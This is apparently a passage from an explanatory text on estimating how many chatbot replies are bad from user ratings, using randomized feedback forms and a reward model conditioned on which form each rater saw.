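The form removed 1,600 complaints and added 400 thumbs-up. If it has no effect on satisfied users, about 400 of the missing complaints were replaced by false approvals and 1,200 by no rating at all. She can then apply a separate correction to each group.

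The test alone doesn't show how many replies were bad. The 4,000 complaints could come from 5,000 bad replies or from 50,000, because most users stayed silent in both halves. A third group could settle this if nearly everyone in it responded. Suppose this group sees no form but is asked for one tap before the next message, and users give a thumbs-up to 54 per cent of all replies and a thumbs-down to 36 per cent. Only 10 per cent are then unrated, so between 54 and 64 per cent of the replies must be good. Because the groups are random, the same range applies to the original two halves, and in the half without the form, between 8.7 and 11.1 per cent of the bad replies drew a complaint. But people who have to tap something may tap whatever is nearest, so the developer should vary the order of the buttons and have experts check a sample.

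Randomly varying whether raters face the form could also expose the bias they share. In the parking example, the answer with the misleading argument gets more approval than the better one only when raters face the form, so comparing raters with and without it shows which answer the form favours. Few answers receive enough ratings for a direct comparison, but a reward model could learn the pattern across many answers if the developer included the form each rater saw as an input during training. She would then set that input to "no form" when scoring answers. Random assignment gives a reason to expect this to work, but it still needs a test on real feedback. It would also correct only for the form, since a rater who overlooks the flaw in the argument will approve the answer either way.
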